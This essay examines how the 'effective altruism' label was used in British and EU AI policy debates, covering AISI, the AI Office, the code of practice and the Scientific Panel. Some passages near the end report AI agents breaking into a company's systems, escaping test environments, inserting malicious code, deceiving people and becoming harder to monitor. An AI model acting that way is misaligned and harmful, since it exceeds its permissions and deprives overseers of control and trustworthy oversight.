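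In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham openly attributed his concern to AISI, other leaders and conversations with the AI companies, some of whose people had told him that governments needed to intervene. He read out a warning from AISI that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, although the institute stressed that this was highly uncertain. He also gave Sunak credit for creating the institute.

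The most lasting effect of the decisions of 2023 is probably that a prime minister from another party now relies on an institute that grew out of the Taskforce. Some of the institute's early staff and partners came from EA-funded groups, and critics can reasonably call that influence. But AISI can now cite its own tests, and Burnham heard similar warnings from elsewhere, so he did not have to share the donors' philosophy to take the institute seriously.

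Support for compulsory checks had also spread well beyond those groups. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release, much as regulators assess aircraft and medicines. She contrasted AISI's £80 million with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year.

The next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring such tests. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that British rules could do little to slow development in the United States and China, and might leave Britain without the technology it needed to defend itself. He also said that Britain relies on sector-by-sector oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).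 Ministers had chosen that approach in the white paper of March 2023.

Reynolds's fear is plausible, because a company that disliked British rules could release its models elsewhere first. It is less convincing as an objection to a narrow law on testing. Several leading companies already let AISI examine their models, so a law requiring them to continue would be a small burden unless they wanted to be free to stop. If ministers share his fear that companies might withhold their products, those companies have considerable power over British policy without lobbying. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the G20 talks finish, but the leaders' summit is not due until November 2027.

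## How has the charge been used in EU politics?

In Brussels, journalists, researchers and digital-rights groups have used the label "effective altruism" more than politicians or companies have. POLITICO applied it to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in late 2022, a year before France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. The best-documented statements from that dispute are about competitiveness, conflicts of interest and the dangers of the technology, and do not mention the movement.

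### The dispute of November 2023

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, objected to regulating models at all. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2023) reproduced on 16 November, Mensch compared a foundation model to a programming language: "We don't regulate the C language because one can use it to develop malware." He wanted the law to ban the malware instead. But unlike a programming language, a model can write malware on request, and its developer's choices in training affect whether it will.

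Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP, also rejected the three governments' plan. "We cannot close our eyes to the risks," he wrote, as quoted in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023). Voss said that even self-regulation would need minimum standards for transparency, cybersecurity and information, which a consumer group with no interest in extinction could also have requested.

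The angriest exchange was about money and connections, but the accuser was FLI's president, Max Tegmark. On 26 November he argued on X with Cédric O, the former French minister who was lobbying for Mistral, and wrote that "former officeholders should not engage in political activities related to their former portfolio". *AI 40 a vision from Vitalik* (Mowshowitz, 2023) reports that Tegmark also called O's conduct hypocritical and said it looked like corruption. O and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were "if anything less kind" in reply. Mowshowitz shares Tegmark's fears about AI and is not a neutral witness.

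Jaan Tallinn also took part under his own name, co-writing an opinion article with FLI's Risto Uuk. Mowshowitz cites it while arguing that an exemption for developers would leave European start-ups to prove the safety of models they had not built. Critics can fairly call the article direct lobbying by a donor.

In the same month, people on X were treating effective altruism as a "folk devil", in Mowshowitz's phrase. Mistral and its allies could have borrowed this attack, but warnings about Europe's competitiveness were more likely to persuade ministers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), the people who started the open letter from 150 European companies included O, Airbus chair René Obermann and technology investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg.

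### Similar complaints with opposite aims

The label became more common after the negotiations had ended. In a January 2024 commentary, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2024) called longtermism "a flawed philosophy", linked it closely to effective altruism and warned countries still working on AI laws that it was taking root among AI researchers. CEPS criticised Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for mentioning human extinction in her 2023 State of the Union speech, but added that the idea "thankfully doesn't appear in the AI Act".

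Mensch came closest to making an industry version of the charge in April 2024, when he called the fascination with artificial general intelligence "very religious". *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024) presents this as a criticism of American technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Mensch did not name effective altruism, and Parliament had passed the AI Act a month earlier. The remark also suited his company, Mistral, which competed with OpenAI.

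Digital-rights groups share Mensch's distrust of predictions about superintelligence but want different laws. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) names longtermism and effective altruism, and says today's models "already demand urgent governance". If a recruitment firm used a biased model, Mensch would regulate only the firm's use of it, whereas AlgorithmWatch would also impose duties on the developer.

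Rights groups have also blamed companies more often than donors. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI executives to the tobacco industry. It describes a politician, evidently von der Leyen, who repeated the extinction warning, praised American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. According to the article, the executives probably noticed how well the warning worked rather than planning the strategy in secret. But the order of events is weak evidence that talk of extinction led to the push to weaken the Act, because the Commission was also under pressure from Washington and over competitiveness.

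### The AI Office's safety unit

Who holds these views became more important once the EU had a regulator for AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). Its safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

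The journalist Luca Bertuzzi made the most direct allegation about these officials in March 2026. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), he wrote that "many officials" in the unit had links to effective altruism and that the movement's catastrophe-focused agenda held "increasing sway". The article describes a contest between effective altruism and a human-rights tradition of AI ethics over which risks matter most. Bertuzzi had earlier reported on how Mistral's lobbying helped Microsoft and Google, so the allegation did not come from someone who usually took the companies' side.

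MLex, a news service on regulation, published the article as a comment piece for subscribers. The public summary names no officials, gives no number and does not define what counts as a link. In a unit of about 40, "many" could mean 10 or 30. A link could be a job at a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, a training fellowship or membership of a university discussion group. These would affect an official's judgment to very different degrees. Bertuzzi wrote only that the agenda "could influence" how the office regulates companies. The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly.

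The overlap is partly a result of the AI Act, which requires the office to supervise models that carry systemic risk. In the early 2020s, most people experienced in testing models for dangerous abilities had worked either for AI companies or for organisations that had received money from EA donors. If the office had excluded both groups, it would have struggled to find staff. The hiring is therefore understandable, but officials with similar training may still overlook the same things.

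So far, the office's enforcement shows little sign of a strong concern with distant risks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Officials from a human-rights background would probably have asked most of these questions too, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

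According to Uuk, Voss complained that the office's enforcement of the duty to guard against loss of control was "not on the level" he wanted. The July break-in was also hard to punish because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code of practice on general-purpose models for the Commission. In September 2024 the Commission chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Matthias Samwald, a researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on identifying and assessing risk. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance, which was chaired by Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP and a critic of large technology companies.

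Anderljung has the clearest connection to the donors, through GovAI's grants from Moskovitz's foundation and Tallinn. Bengio's institute, Mila, had one Open Philanthropy grant among many sources of money. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, credited much of the code's adoption to the vice-chairs' practical knowledge and long hours. Because the drafting relied on part-time experts, people with that knowledge and time would have had considerable influence over the wording.

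The final code, from July 2025, treats some risks more strictly than others.

| Risk | Whose priority | Treatment in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | EA-funded groups and security services | Providers must always assess it |
| Loss of human control | EA-funded groups | Providers must always assess it |
| Cyber-attacks | EA-funded groups and security services | Providers must always assess it |
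| Harmful manipulation | FLI and rights groups | Providers must always assess it |
| Discrimination | Rights groups | Providers consider it and decide whether it is a systemic risk |
| Privacy and free expression | Rights groups | Providers consider them and decide whether they are systemic risks |

These duties apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company that concluded its model posed no large-scale risk of discrimination could stop assessing that risk, but it still had to assess the risk from biological weapons. Rights groups wanted firmer duties on discrimination and other fundamental rights.

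Critics at the time gave a different explanation from Bertuzzi's thesis, though the list looks like evidence for it. In March 2025 several MEPs wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, about plans to make some duties voluntary. Computing's *MEPs warn EU against weakening landmark AI rules* says these duties included measures against violent content, false content and interference in democratic processes. Meyer's (2025) *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* reports that lawmakers who had helped to shape the Act blamed American technology companies and the Trump administration. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* also blames the companies, and quotes a confidential Meta paper that called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

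Company pressure would explain the changes between drafts at least as well as EA influence. The first draft's list of systemic risks included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final list included neither as a separate item. Automated AI research is one of the main fears of people who worry about losing control of AI, so if people worried about extinction had controlled the drafting, they would have had every reason to keep it. However, even if companies were the ones asking for a shorter list, experts in extreme risks may have argued more effectively for keeping weapons and loss of control on it than anyone did for keeping discrimination.

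### The Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed two advisory bodies for the AI Act on 1 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts focuses on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. A separate Advisory Forum includes companies, academics and civil society, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has a permanent role in it. In November the forum's members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, as one of two co-chairs.

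The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, Stieffatre explains in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The forum has no such power. People with a background in extreme risks are well represented on the panel, while rights groups have their formal place in the forum.

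The panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whose founding grant came from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity much older than effective altruism. He previously ran the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel includes three current and two former members of the Leverhulme Centre.

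Moës has led The Future Society, one of the groups Tallinn and FLI have funded. In November 2026 The Future Society helped organise an open letter asking EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on frontier AI, using fines and removal from the market if necessary. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, but an AI company facing a fine would notice that the vice-chair's organisation had campaigned for tough enforcement.

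Several ordinary members come from the same professional circle. Anderljung is one, and Cassidy Nelson has worked on biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix are from Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk and Michael Chen have worked at METR, formerly ARC Evals. Both organisations were partners of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. But the European Commission's list also includes Judith Simon, a philosopher who studies the ethics of technology, Michèle Finck, a law professor, and Walter Quattrociocchi, who researches misinformation.

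National quotas limited how far any network could dominate the scientific panel. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, complained that member governments had insisted on at least one expert from each country and on reserving 80% of seats for the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. He would have preferred more leading specialists, including independent evaluators and think-tank experts. That would probably have brought in more people from EA-funded groups, which train and employ many such specialists. In the end, ten of the 60 members came from outside the countries with reserved seats.

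### Do the independence rules cover donors?

The panel's independence rules cover ties to AI companies. Stieffatre reports that an expert may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a model provider during their term. Former employees can serve, so Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, can be a member.

The ban does not cover philanthropic money, because a grant-making foundation is not a provider of AI models. A member who took €5,000 from Anthropic to test a model would break the rule, but the same member would not break it if an Anthropic shareholder gave their think tank €5 million, though that payment could matter much more to the think tank's future. This gap is important because Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic.

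Members must publicly declare their interests, and the Commission has published these declarations with their biographies. Readers can compare them with the grant databases. But if a declaration named an employer and not its donors, readers would have to look up the donors themselves, and most people would never do that.

The gap seems to have worried few people when the Commission was setting up the panel. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, urged the Commission to eliminate conflicts of interest because managing them would be impossible. Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan, who signed it, accused AI companies of spending heavily on think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly. They did not mention foundations, although their reasoning applies to any donor with a stake in the outcome.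 Zenner, by contrast, thought ties to industry were acceptable as long as enough members had none and the panel as a whole was impartial.

Shrishak and Ryan also warned that companies could get the Commission's decisions overturned in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, citing a March 2024 judgment in a dispute between a drug company and the European Medicines Agency. An AI company challenging a decision could use Bertuzzi's allegation to argue that the experts behind an alert belonged to a movement with fixed views about AI. It would still have to convince judges that a grant to an expert's employer made the expert partial.

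A rule on philanthropic money would also affect rights groups. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) is a strategy for enforcing the AI Act, written on behalf of the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations, and addressed to civil society groups and their funders. These foundations are not known for owning shares in AI developers, so requiring experts to disclose their donors' investments would distinguish rights groups from groups with effective-altruist funders better than a ban on grants would.

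On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves. This is close to the agenda Bertuzzi described. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the first two subjects, so the panel's advice may have reached the officials who wrote the questions. But the incidents had been in the news since the summer, and discussing them was part of the job of a panel on systemic risk.

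### The American attacks of September 2026

In mid-September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name, after several prominent people in AI called for slower development. Scribner reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and that its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, reports that on 16 September an X account linked to the department posted that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Trump called fears of AI a hoax, and his administration argued that the movement's view of safety would let China win the AI race. Forlini reports that critics saw the campaign as a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

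European leaders had called for limits on AI before the attacks began. On 11 September, Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, listed the EU among those who had spent the week doing so. No leading European politician appears to have adopted the American slogan afterwards. Virkkunen told a conference that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite Washington's opposition. Uuk adds that the EU backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

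Uuk works for FLI and chooses what goes into its newsletter, so the newsletter is not a neutral guide to European opinion, but these items come from POLITICO's reporting. In them, Virkkunen resists the American position without defending effective altruism. She cited AI agents that had escaped their test environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people, and argued that regulation builds the trust innovation needs. Her argument does not depend on any view about the value of future generations.

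European opponents of regulation also had less use for the label than American ones, because they had already delayed the Act's high-risk rules by warning about competitiveness. A politician who copied Trump's attack would have seemed to be taking orders from Washington, an accusation MEPs had made against the Commission in 2025. The idea that AI safety is a foreign billionaires' project might still appeal to some European parties, but by then the loudest critics of AI safety were American officials.

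Some MEPs have been willing to appear with the campaigners. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes a discussion with MEPs in *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. Ondřej Kolář thanked PauseAI's chief executive for "sharing the worries I have", and Saskia Bricmont said that the "wake-up call" was coming from AI companies' own chief executives. Two months after the American attacks, the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined The Future Society's open letter on enforcement.
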